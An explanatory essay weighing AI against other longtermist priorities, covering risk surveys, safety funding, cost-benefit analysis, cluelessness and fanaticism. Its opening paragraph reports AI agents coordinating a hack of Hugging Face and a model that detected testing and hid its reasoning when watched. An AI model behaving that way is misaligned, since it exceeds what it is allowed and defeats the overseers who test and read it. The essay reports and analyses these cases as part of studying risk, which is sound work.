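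Some recent evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI agents coordinated over several days. This falls far short of overpowering humanity, but it is much closer to the feared behaviour than pausing a game of Tetris. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The two main ways of checking a model's safety, testing its behaviour and reading its reasoning, have therefore both started to become less reliable.

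### What surveys of AI risk measure

Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median was again 5%, but the mean was about 16% because some respondents gave very high answers.

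Other respondents answered a version that named a cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the version that named no cause, even though a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey is poor evidence for any particular number, but it is good evidence that serious concern is common among AI researchers.

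The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey covered only catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, so its medians are not directly comparable with this 5%. A takeover that left nearly everyone alive would count in the AI Impacts survey but not in the Institute's. A human dictatorship maintained by AI, one of the outcomes longtermists fear most, would not clearly count in either.

Voters are also worried about AI, but they don't rank it as a top issue. Thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes polling by David Shor in which 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". That statement is doubly hedged, so agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to much. The same voters ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

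### Lasting outcomes other than extinction

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the outcome of advanced AI depends on more than alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what people intend. They expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so improve rapidly, to bring a series of "grand challenges". These include AI takeover, new weapons, concentration of power, the locking in of values, digital minds, space governance, competitive pressures, damage to public reasoning, abundance, and challenges not yet foreseen.

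Concentration of power could be a problem even if alignment succeeds, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a tyrant. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI systems. But these measures could make loss of control more likely. Shulman and Thornley point out that rival developers may cut corners, and that the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. With more developers, at least one is more likely to be badly wrong. A longtermist who ranks AI first therefore still has to decide which AI risk to reduce.

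Decisions about digital minds could matter even more in the long run, because conscious software could be copied until it vastly outnumbered people. A society that gave such minds no protection might create enormous suffering. If it gave political rights to software that felt nothing, it might hand over power for no benefit to anyone. Nobody yet knows how to tell which of these mistakes a society would be making by passing a particular law.

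MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't leave all such questions to a trustworthy superintelligence, because some challenges will arrive before one exists and some solutions are available only in advance. For example, two countries that think they are equally likely to win the race to superintelligence might both agree to divide the resources of space evenly, but once one of them had won, it would have little reason to share. Human institutions may also be too slow. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

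These arguments strengthen the case for AI as a broad category, partly because the category has grown. AI is more likely to rank first if space law and new weapons both count as AI issues. But funders choose between projects, and a good case for research on loss of control is little evidence that drafting a treaty on asteroid mining is valuable.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Most discussions of AI catastrophe focus on a single decisive event, such as a takeover. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts this with accumulative existential risk. AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption might each be survivable, but over time they could worsen one another and weaken the institutions that help societies recover. Eventually, a shock that a more resilient society would have survived could cause an irreversible collapse.

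Suppose a severe global shock is certain this century, and a healthy society would have a 1% chance of never recovering from it. If years of AI-related damage raise that chance to 5%, AI has added four percentage points of existential risk, more than Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. A forecaster might still record the event as a war or a financial crisis rather than an AI catastrophe.

If Kasirzadeh is right, work on fraud or surveillance also reduces existential risk, which weakens the complaint that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. But it is hard to explain why the gradual collapse Kasirzadeh describes would be permanent, since societies have recovered from terrible disasters and a slow decline gives people time to respond. It is easier to explain why a takeover would last, because whoever is in control could prevent a recovery.

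### Effects on other risks

AI could also increase or reduce nearly every other risk. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has urged governments to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons, where a fault could start a war.

Ord's figures illustrate how much this could matter. He puts total existential risk at 1 in 6 and AI risk at 1 in 10. If the risks are independent, the combined risk from everything other than AI is about 7.4%. Halving that non-AI risk would lower the total from 16.7% to 13.3%, and doubling it would raise the total to 23.3%. Either change would be at least as large as his estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics.

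Nobody knows whether advanced AI is more likely to raise or lower the other risks. The possibility that it could affect them is a good reason to care how AI develops, but it is not enough to decide whether to slow it down. Someone who expects AI to halve the other risks, for example, has a reason to want it sooner.

### Nearness

Ord reached his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Respondents in the 2022 survey expected faster progress, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2059 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was planning for the possibility of transformative AI within the next few years. If the chance of arrival this century is 95% and the chance of catastrophe on arrival stays at 20%, the risk rises from 10% to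 19%.

For a longtermist, a catastrophe in 2030 is hardly worse than one in 2080, since nearly all of the future is lost either way. Nearness matters because the chance to prevent the catastrophe may soon be gone, whereas work on a more distant danger can wait. But nearness also makes some work less useful, since a research programme that needs 20 years will achieve little if superintelligence arrives in five.

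### Money and people

Greaves and MacAskill's figure of less than $30 million a year for AI safety is badly out of date. Coefficient Giving, the foundation they had in mind, committed more than ten times as much in August 2026 alone. The table's totals for the whole field add up funding from the 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). They are rough and include a few grants twice.

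| Funding | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| Thirteen AI safety funders | No figure | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion expected |

These totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Some public money is also available, though much less. A fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute has £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

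The total for 2026 is about 60 times the old $30 million. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion, $100 given to AI safety now saves about 1.7 lives on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, down from 100. That is still more than 60 times what bednets achieve. But if existential risk also stays at 20% in every future century, as in Thorstad's pessimistic case, $100 now saves less than 0.001 lives, about a thirtieth of what bednets achieve. At the old total it would have saved 0.05 lives, more than bednets do, so the size of the field now affects whether the argument survives his objection.

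The workforce has grown more slowly than the money. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar activities. One commenter argued that this counts only people at AI safety organisations and misses many academics who do similar work under another name. Another thought it overcounted at some broader institutes. Even if the true number is several times higher, the field would still be tiny for a problem that may carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe.

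Far more money may become available. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes model safety and defence against biological threats. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The company's pledge would be worth $75 billion at that valuation, though much of it may go to other causes.

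Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models what might happen if such money reached AI safety. In the main scenario, donors want to give $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it responsibly. The field can't absorb the full amount until 2033, and by then about $20 billion has piled up unspent. The model is too pessimistic about the near term, since it predicts $0.41 billion for 2027 and funders expect to give over four times that in 2026. But it could still be right that donations will grow faster than the field's ability to use them, since Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

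More money from AI fortunes also creates a conflict of interest, because some donors who fund scrutiny of AI companies will be richer if those companies do well. Manifund notes two attempts to deal with this. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their staff. By default, Coefficient Giving and its main backers donate any stakes they acquire in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

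Some AI safety work remains badly underfunded. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", partly because charity rules make independent organisations hard to fund. A donor who found a legal way to fund this work might therefore do much more good per dollar in Beijing than in San Francisco.

### How organisations have moved towards AI

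80,000 Hours used to spread its attention across many global problems. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that new work would concentrate on helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go safely. It gave three reasons: AGI might arrive within a decade, the risks were significant, and few people were working on them. All twelve posts that 80,000 Hours (2026) published on its Substack between 24 September and 30 November were about AI.

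Other organisations have also shifted towards AI. The Long-Term Future Fund has become the Transformative AI Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34 million in funding in 2025, with 86% going to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient Giving is a partial exception, since it is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare.

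These decisions are weak evidence that AI deserves its rank. Many of the people involved know one another, read the same forecasts and get money from the same few donors, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it independently.

### Whether the priority needs longtermism

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety. It starts from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

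The calculation runs as follows:

1. Over the next century, the risk is 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. These are Ord's figures. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%.
2. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade.
3. Each catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
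4. A package of preventive measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
5. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. If the whole benefit comes ten years later, a 7% yearly discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.
7. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them is about $517 billion.

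The package's benefits exceed its costs even if only Americans alive today count. Most of the inputs are also conservative. With a central estimate of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The fourth step is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about our own. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the claim means but provides no evidence for it. On the cautious inputs, the package has to remove about 4% of the decade's risk to be worthwhile for living Americans. If the true risk is a tenth of Ord's figures, it has to remove over 40%, which is much harder to believe.

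The calculation also has less to do with AI than it first appears. Of Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs of about $320 billion, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for protection against pandemics. The AI spending is still easy to justify because it is so small. It would pay for itself if it averted about one in 540 of the decade's expected AI catastrophes, or about one in 50 if Ord's AI estimate is ten times too high. But charities alone now expect to spend $1.85 billion a year, more than the $1 billion a year in this budget, so the case for government spending today depends on how much good it would add to theirs.

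Another difficulty with using Ord's 10% is that it covers every existential catastrophe caused by unaligned AI, and some of these might leave most people alive. Shulman and Thornley treat all of them as killing at least 5 billion people. Living under a hostile AI would be terrible for present people, but a method that puts a price only on deaths would not count that harm.

### What longtermism adds

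Concern for people alive today can justify work on AI without ranking it far above everything else, as Shulman and Thornley's figures show.

| Danger | Catastrophe that kills most people this century | Existential catastrophe this century |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% or more | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.1% |

AI is twice as likely as nuclear war to kill most people, but 100 times as likely to destroy humanity's long-term potential. For someone focused on present people, nuclear work is therefore the better choice if an extra dollar removes more than twice as large a share of nuclear risk as it would of AI risk. For a longtermist, the share would have to be more than 100 times as large.

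Longtermism also justifies spending on things that do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge that would save very few present lives, but whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. They suggest that governments pay for such projects only as far as citizens want them to. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each per year, that would provide $1.65 billion annually.

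A government guided by strong longtermism would go much further, and might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, raise taxes, and cut pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would reject this. They also think it would reduce existential risk only slightly more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would, because the best projects would already have funding and protective measures make one another less useful. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of it spreading would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but by only 0.25 if a monitoring system had already halved the chance that its spread causes a catastrophe.

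Diminishing returns of this kind are plausible, but nobody has measured them for AI. If controlling superintelligence requires a very expensive effort, or a pause that deprives people alive today of years of better medicine, the two approaches could lead to quite different policies.

### The case for putting another danger first

Sceptics can accept that AI might be dangerous and still prefer to spend money where the evidence is better, such as on pandemics, which have a historical record. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, the yearly chance is 1%, and cutting it by a fifth is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in their package cost less than that, so the case for them, unlike the case for AI safety, doesn't depend on an estimate of an event that has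 never happened.

Nuclear weapons also exist already, and have come close to being used several times. Some estimates of the danger are far higher than Ord's. Luisa Rodriguez compiled an estimate from experts and superforecasters that puts the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year, or about 32% over a century. If such a war usually killed billions through famine, it would be a greater threat to people alive today than AI is on Ord's figures. But Shulman and Thornley themselves put the risk of full-scale nuclear war this century at only about 3%, and scientists disagree about how badly the smoke would damage harvests.

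Better evidence about a risk makes the estimate more reliable, but it doesn't make the risk larger. A longtermist can therefore argue that a poorly understood 5% risk of losing the whole future still deserves more effort than a well-understood risk that civilisation would probably survive. This argument is much weaker if the 5% could as plausibly be 0.05%. The forecasters with the best records gave AI only a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100.

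## Unknown consequences and tiny probabilities

Two other objections challenge the use of expected value itself, so they can't be answered by correcting an estimate of AI risk and redoing the calculation. One is that we may be unable to say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad, even in expectation, a predicament philosophers call cluelessness. The other is that maximising expected value seems to lead to absurd choices when success is extremely unlikely but would do an enormous amount of good. Maximising expected value in such cases is called fanaticism.

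### Unforeseeable effects that cancel out

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a cathedral musician in Passau who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that all our actions have consequences we can't foresee, and that these matter far more than the ones we can. If he is right, we have hardly any idea which actions have the best results.

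In *Cluelessness*, Greaves accepts much of this. Even helping an old woman across the road can change which children other people conceive, and everything those children later do. The actual good and bad effects almost certainly won't balance out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by 1 unit, the total is typically about 100 units from zero. With a million effects, it is about 1,000.

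In expectation, however, the unknown consequences cancel out. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her on the pavement does, so only the foreseeable benefit of helping her remains.

Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, under which two possibilities get the same probability when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Careless use of the principle leads to contradictions. If we know only that a book has a cover of a single colour, treating "red" and "not red" alike gives red a probability of 1/2, but treating ten colours alike gives it 1/10. Greaves replies that some restricted version must still be right, since medical statistics depends on similar reasoning. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* defends the weaker claim that a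 rescuer can reasonably keep estimating the benefit at one life saved until given a compelling reason to change that estimate.

### When the evidence points both ways

Greaves thinks cases are much harder when we have some reasons to expect one option's indirect effects to be better, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. She calls this complex cluelessness. In her example, bednets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population, but it is unclear in which direction, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign-funded healthcare might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide their own. These considerations are too different from one another to cancel by symmetry. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases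 fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

AI safety has the same difficulty. Research might make AI systems safer. It might also make them more useful, which would speed up their development, or reassure a company that a dangerous system is ready for release. Suppose a $1 billion research programme will either lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, raise it by the same amount, or do nothing. Two well-informed people could assign these probabilities:

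| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the programme lowers the risk | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that it raises the risk | 10% | 25% |
| Expected change, in percentage points | −0.001 | +0.00025 |
| Lives saved per $100, with 10¹⁴ future lives | 100 | −25 |

The optimist's result matches Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for the smallest future they consider. The pessimist differs by only 10 to 15 percentage points on each probability, none of which anyone has measured, and concludes that the programme loses 25 lives for every $100 spent. Assuming a larger future doesn't settle the disagreement, since with 10²⁴ lives the two results become a trillion lives saved and 250 billion lost.

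Greaves and MacAskill consider it "overly pessimistic" to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues instead that serious attempts to shape the distant future are prone to backfire because their effects are inherently hard to predict, whereas people trying to do good in the near term can reduce this problem. The risk of backfiring also varies between projects. It is much easier to see how AI research could make AI more dangerous than how searching for asteroids could cause an impact.

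Greaves points out that many ordinary decisions have the same structure, including whether to have children, which job to take and whether a country should go to war. Most people make such choices on incomplete evidence without feeling paralysed. She concludes either that donors worry too much about cluelessness or that conflicting evidence does not fully explain their unease.

### Imprecise credences

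A credence is a degree of belief, such as a 20% probability that the programme will succeed. Some philosophers think that no single number is right when the evidence is this unclear, and that a person should instead have imprecise credences, meaning a set of probability assignments that fit the evidence. In the example, the set would include the optimist's figures and the pessimist's.

This requires a new rule for choosing. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, under which we should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set. The research programme is better than doing nothing on the optimist's figures and worse on the pessimist's, so the rule permits either choice. It also permits choosing either the programme or bednets when comparing those two.

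The options are not exactly equal, because if they were, saving one extra life would make one of them better. Raising the range from between −25 and 100 lives to between −24 and 101 does not settle which is better, because the optimist and the pessimist still disagree about whether the programme does good.

Mogensen applies the rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of a critically ill child. Anti-malaria bednets save a young child's life for about $4,500, on the 2018 figures he uses. If we are uncertain enough about the long-run effects of both, someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer bednets. To many people, this shows that the argument has gone wrong. In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, DiGiovanni (2026) lists Mogensen himself among those who raise this objection. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply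 see which action has better total consequences, because there are far too many for intuition to weigh.

The maximality rule also has a technical fault. Suppose option A saves 10 lives on one assignment and none on another, option B does the reverse, and option C saves 4 on both. C is never the best option, but the rule permits it because neither A nor B beats it on both assignments. Yet tossing a coin between A and B saves 5 lives in expectation on both, which is better than C. Elliott Thornley made a general argument of this kind in the winning entry to a competition for critiques of cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The argument shows that even someone with imprecise credences can rule out some options. It doesn't settle whether to fund the research programme or do nothing, since each is best on one of the assignments.

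Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no rule with a graded one. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The programme's range has a midpoint of 37.5 and a half-width of 62.5, while doing nothing is worth exactly zero, so the programme scores 37.5 ÷ 62.5 = 0.6 in its favour. But the score depends on where the range ends, and it falls to zero if we add one more assignment on which the programme loses 100 lives. One of the competition's judges objected that nobody can say exactly which assignments belong in the set.

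Greaves and MacAskill don't think any plausible amount of imprecision in probabilities defeats strong longtermism. They think no reasonable set of probability assignments includes one on which AI safety spending saves only 0.001 lives per $100, though they are more confident that this figure would be unreasonable as a single best estimate. But their example covers only spending that does too little good, while complex cluelessness concerns spending that might do harm. A probability assignment can make the expected effect of the spending negative without making the risk from AI, or the power of research to affect it, unusually small.

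There are also reasons to keep the set narrow. Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* criticises the view that someone with no evidence about a claim should spread their credence over the whole range from 0 to 1. In some cases, this would make it impossible to learn from experience, because a set that includes every possible starting point will include some that no amount of evidence can move far.

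### Acting on a best guess

The alternative is to settle on one number and accept that it may change. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats credences in cases of complex cluelessness as fragile rather than imprecise. Someone who finds the optimist and the pessimist equally credible can average their results, get 37.5 lives per $100 and fund the research. The average stays positive as long as the optimist gets more than 20% of the weight.

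DiGiovanni objects that any such weighting is arbitrary. If we have no reason to give the optimist 50% rather than 15%, we have no reason to call the programme good. Lewis answers that, in practice, people make better decisions when they force themselves to choose a number. DiGiovanni thinks this is circular, because we already need precise probabilities for the problems we might face to measure which decisions are better on average.

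In a 2020 critique of Greaves and MacAskill's draft, Masrani complains that they compare invented numbers with measured ones. The benefits of bednets are estimated from careful data, whereas nobody has data on how much a grant reduces the risk from superintelligence. He also argues that expected values for the whole future are undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures and the proportion containing a catastrophe depends on how we list them. This second argument proves too much, because an infinite list can have well-defined probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The real difficulty is justifying one set of probabilities over another, which is closer to his first complaint.

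### Ambiguity aversion

Many people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and another contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. People often prefer to bet on the first urn, whatever the colour. Similarly, a donor might prefer bednets because their effects are better documented.

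Greaves and MacAskill reply that altruists should care about how uncertain the world's future is, not how uncertain their own contribution is. Suppose you will already receive $100 if the ball from the second urn is red. Someone now offers you another $100 if the ball from an urn of your choice is black. If you choose the second urn, you are certain to receive exactly $100, even though the probability of winning the new bet is unknown. Similarly, work on pandemics may have an uncertain effect without making humanity's prospects more ambiguous. Those prospects are already very ambiguous, since published estimates of near-term extinction risk range from about 1% to 50%.

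Greaves and MacAskill also think ambiguity aversion is irrational, although some philosophers defend it. Their first reply works only if the project is likely to help. An AI safety programme that might itself cause a catastrophe could add to the ambiguity instead of reducing it.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A newer objection concerns outcomes that neither the optimist nor the pessimist has imagined, rather than the describable ones they have disagreed about so far. The philosopher Joe Roussos raised this objection in 2021, and David Thorstad and Anthony DiGiovanni have since developed it. They call the problem unawareness.

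Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who probably wouldn't have thought of the most important considerations, such as the value of bringing forward the scientific and industrial revolutions. They might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. We may be making mistakes that will look just as bad to our descendants.

Greaves and MacAskill give three replies. First, all models leave out detail, and learning a missing detail can change a decision much as learning any other fact can. The original decision can still have been reasonable given what we knew. Second, they suggest adding a "catch-all" state to the calculation to represent everything we haven't thought of. Third, there may be excellent options that nobody has considered, but this doesn't count against the good ones we know about. The case for strong longtermism needs only one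 far-future option that is good enough.

The catch-all needs a value as well as a probability, and critics doubt that we can give it one. Suppose we average the optimist's and pessimist's results, and put a 20% probability on the catch-all. The known possibilities then contribute 0.8 × 37.5 = 30 lives per $100. If the programme causes an average net loss of more than 150 lives per $100 in the cases we haven't thought of, it does more harm than good in expectation. We can't rule that out by examining those cases, because we don't know what they are.

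DiGiovanni rejects the obvious response, which is to set the value of the catch-all to zero on the grounds that unknown benefits and harms are equally likely. Each important consideration we discover should affect what we expect from the ones we haven't discovered. Our evidence about those points in several directions, so we don't have the symmetry that settles the case of the old woman.

In 2025 DiGiovanni, in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, concluded that we can't compare the expected value of different strategies once we take this into account. His 2026 summary gives the argument three premises:

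1. To justify preferring one action on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, with the same evidence but far greater powers of reasoning, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect this.
3. Our understanding of any action's total consequences is in fact that coarse.

It follows that no action is preferable to any other from an impartial point of view. DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters, because we can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate. But longtermism would lose its main reason for recommending anything, including work on AI.

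A common objection is that we make sensible decisions without being aware of every possibility, even when booking a holiday. DiGiovanni answers that what matters is whether the choice depends on arbitrary assumptions about what we have missed. We understand holidays fairly well, while people trying to improve the whole future have repeatedly discovered considerations that turn an apparent benefit into a harm. The third premise, that every pair of actions is beyond comparison, is therefore the most open to challenge, since a history of mistakes shows that our judgements are unreliable but not that they are worthless. Lewis points out that forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions and thinks similar reasoning should give us guesses that are better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that intuitions about the distant future may reflect which ideas happen to occur to us.

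Commenters on DiGiovanni's summary suggested ignoring the argument even if it might be right. They reasoned that if it is wrong, we can use expected value to decide what to do, and if it is right, no other action has better consequences. This reasoning works for someone who cares only about total consequences, but someone who also values honesty or helping people nearby might sacrifice these by acting on a calculation that may mean nothing.

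Another proposal, called bracketing, is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide on the rest. A donor might then ignore the distant future and buy bednets, because the benefit to children is clear. If bracketing works, it supports ordinary charity and weakens the case for longtermism. But judges in the competition worried that it may give no clear answer either. Bednets will probably be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the result depends on how we group these people before setting any aside.

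The competition drew 76 essays in August 2026. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the judges did not change their minds significantly and withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

### Fanaticism

Even if we knew that an action could only help, its expected value might depend, disturbingly, on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

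Fanaticism, in its general form, is the claim that for any certain good and any probability above zero, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble better. It seems to leave us open to what Bostrom called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to create a vast number of happy lives in return. If you think there is any chance he is telling the truth, and that chance doesn't shrink as fast as the promise grows, he can get your wallet by promising enough lives.

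Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. Their example starts with a thousand lives saved for certain. Each step reduces the chance of success by 1% of its current level and multiplies the number of lives by ten.

| Step | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10³ |
| 1 | 99% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 98% | 10⁵ |
| 100 | 37% | 10¹⁰³ |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10¹⁰⁰³ |
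| 2,750 | 1 in a trillion | 10²⁷⁵³ |

Each gamble looks better than the one before it. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 people, for example, seems clearly better than saving 1,000 for certain. But if every step is an improvement, the last gamble should be better than the first.

There are three ways to respond. The first, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, is to accept every step and prefer the final gamble. The second, which they call timid, is to reject some step. At that step, no increase in the number of lives, however large, can make up for a slightly lower chance of success. The third is to accept every step but deny that the final gamble is better than the first. This makes our preferences intransitive, so we could pay a small fee for each of 2,750 trades and then pay again to return to where we started.

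The largest numbers in the table are physically impossible, but the problem doesn't depend on them. If we start with 1,000 certain lives, and each step halves the chance and multiplies the lives by ten, then after 40 steps the probability is below one in a trillion and the payoff is 10⁴³ lives, fewer than in Newberry's largest scenario. However, these steps are less compelling, since a cautious person might refuse even the first, which swaps 1,000 certain lives for an even chance of 10,000.

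Hayden Wilkinson uses a similar chain in his 2022 paper *In Defense of Fanaticism* and adds further arguments. One applies if we avoid fanaticism by saying that each extra happy life adds less value the more such lives there have already been. As on the average view, whether a gamble is worthwhile could then depend on events we can't affect, such as how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also argues that opponents of fanaticism may have to make choices that they know they would reject if they learned more. He finds these implications harder to accept than fanaticism itself.

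Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to agree, but they call this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, because research on alternatives is still at an early stage. Wilkinson's case is also comparative, showing that avoiding fanaticism has unwelcome implications. Someone who finds it absurd to let a thousand people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance may be willing to accept those implications.

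### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he would normally ignore. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. These thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and it is hard to say what evidence could favour one over the other.

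Any threshold also creates a sudden jump in value. With Buffon's, the chance of success falls only from 1.004 to 0.994 in 10,000 between steps 916 and 917, but that drop would be enough to make a gamble that saves an enormous number of lives in expectation worthless.

The answer can also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A 1% chance of dying in the next year is well above a threshold of 1 in 10,000. But if we count death on each day as a separate outcome, each has a probability of about 1 in 36,500, and we would ignore the whole risk. One way to avoid this is to rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore those at the extremes, until their combined probability reaches the threshold.

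Under that version, we would still ignore serious dangers. Suppose two medicines each save one patient, but one of them also has a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people. That risk amounts to 50 expected deaths, yet under Buffon's threshold the medicines are equally good. We could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but we would then still choose the dangerous medicine if it were slightly cheaper.

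Small risks also add up across people. If ten million people each ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, about ten people will die. A rule that seems sensible for each person can therefore be disastrous when everyone follows it.

### Which objection applies to AI

An AI risk of several percent is large enough that people can take it seriously without being fanatics, but a particular decision may change that risk by only a tiny amount.

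On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of careful spending has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. They compare this with the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride or a 500-mile drive. People wear helmets and seat belts to reduce risks of that size without being called fanatics. The comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because a helmet costs very little, whereas the $1 billion would save 250,000 lives if spent on bednets instead.

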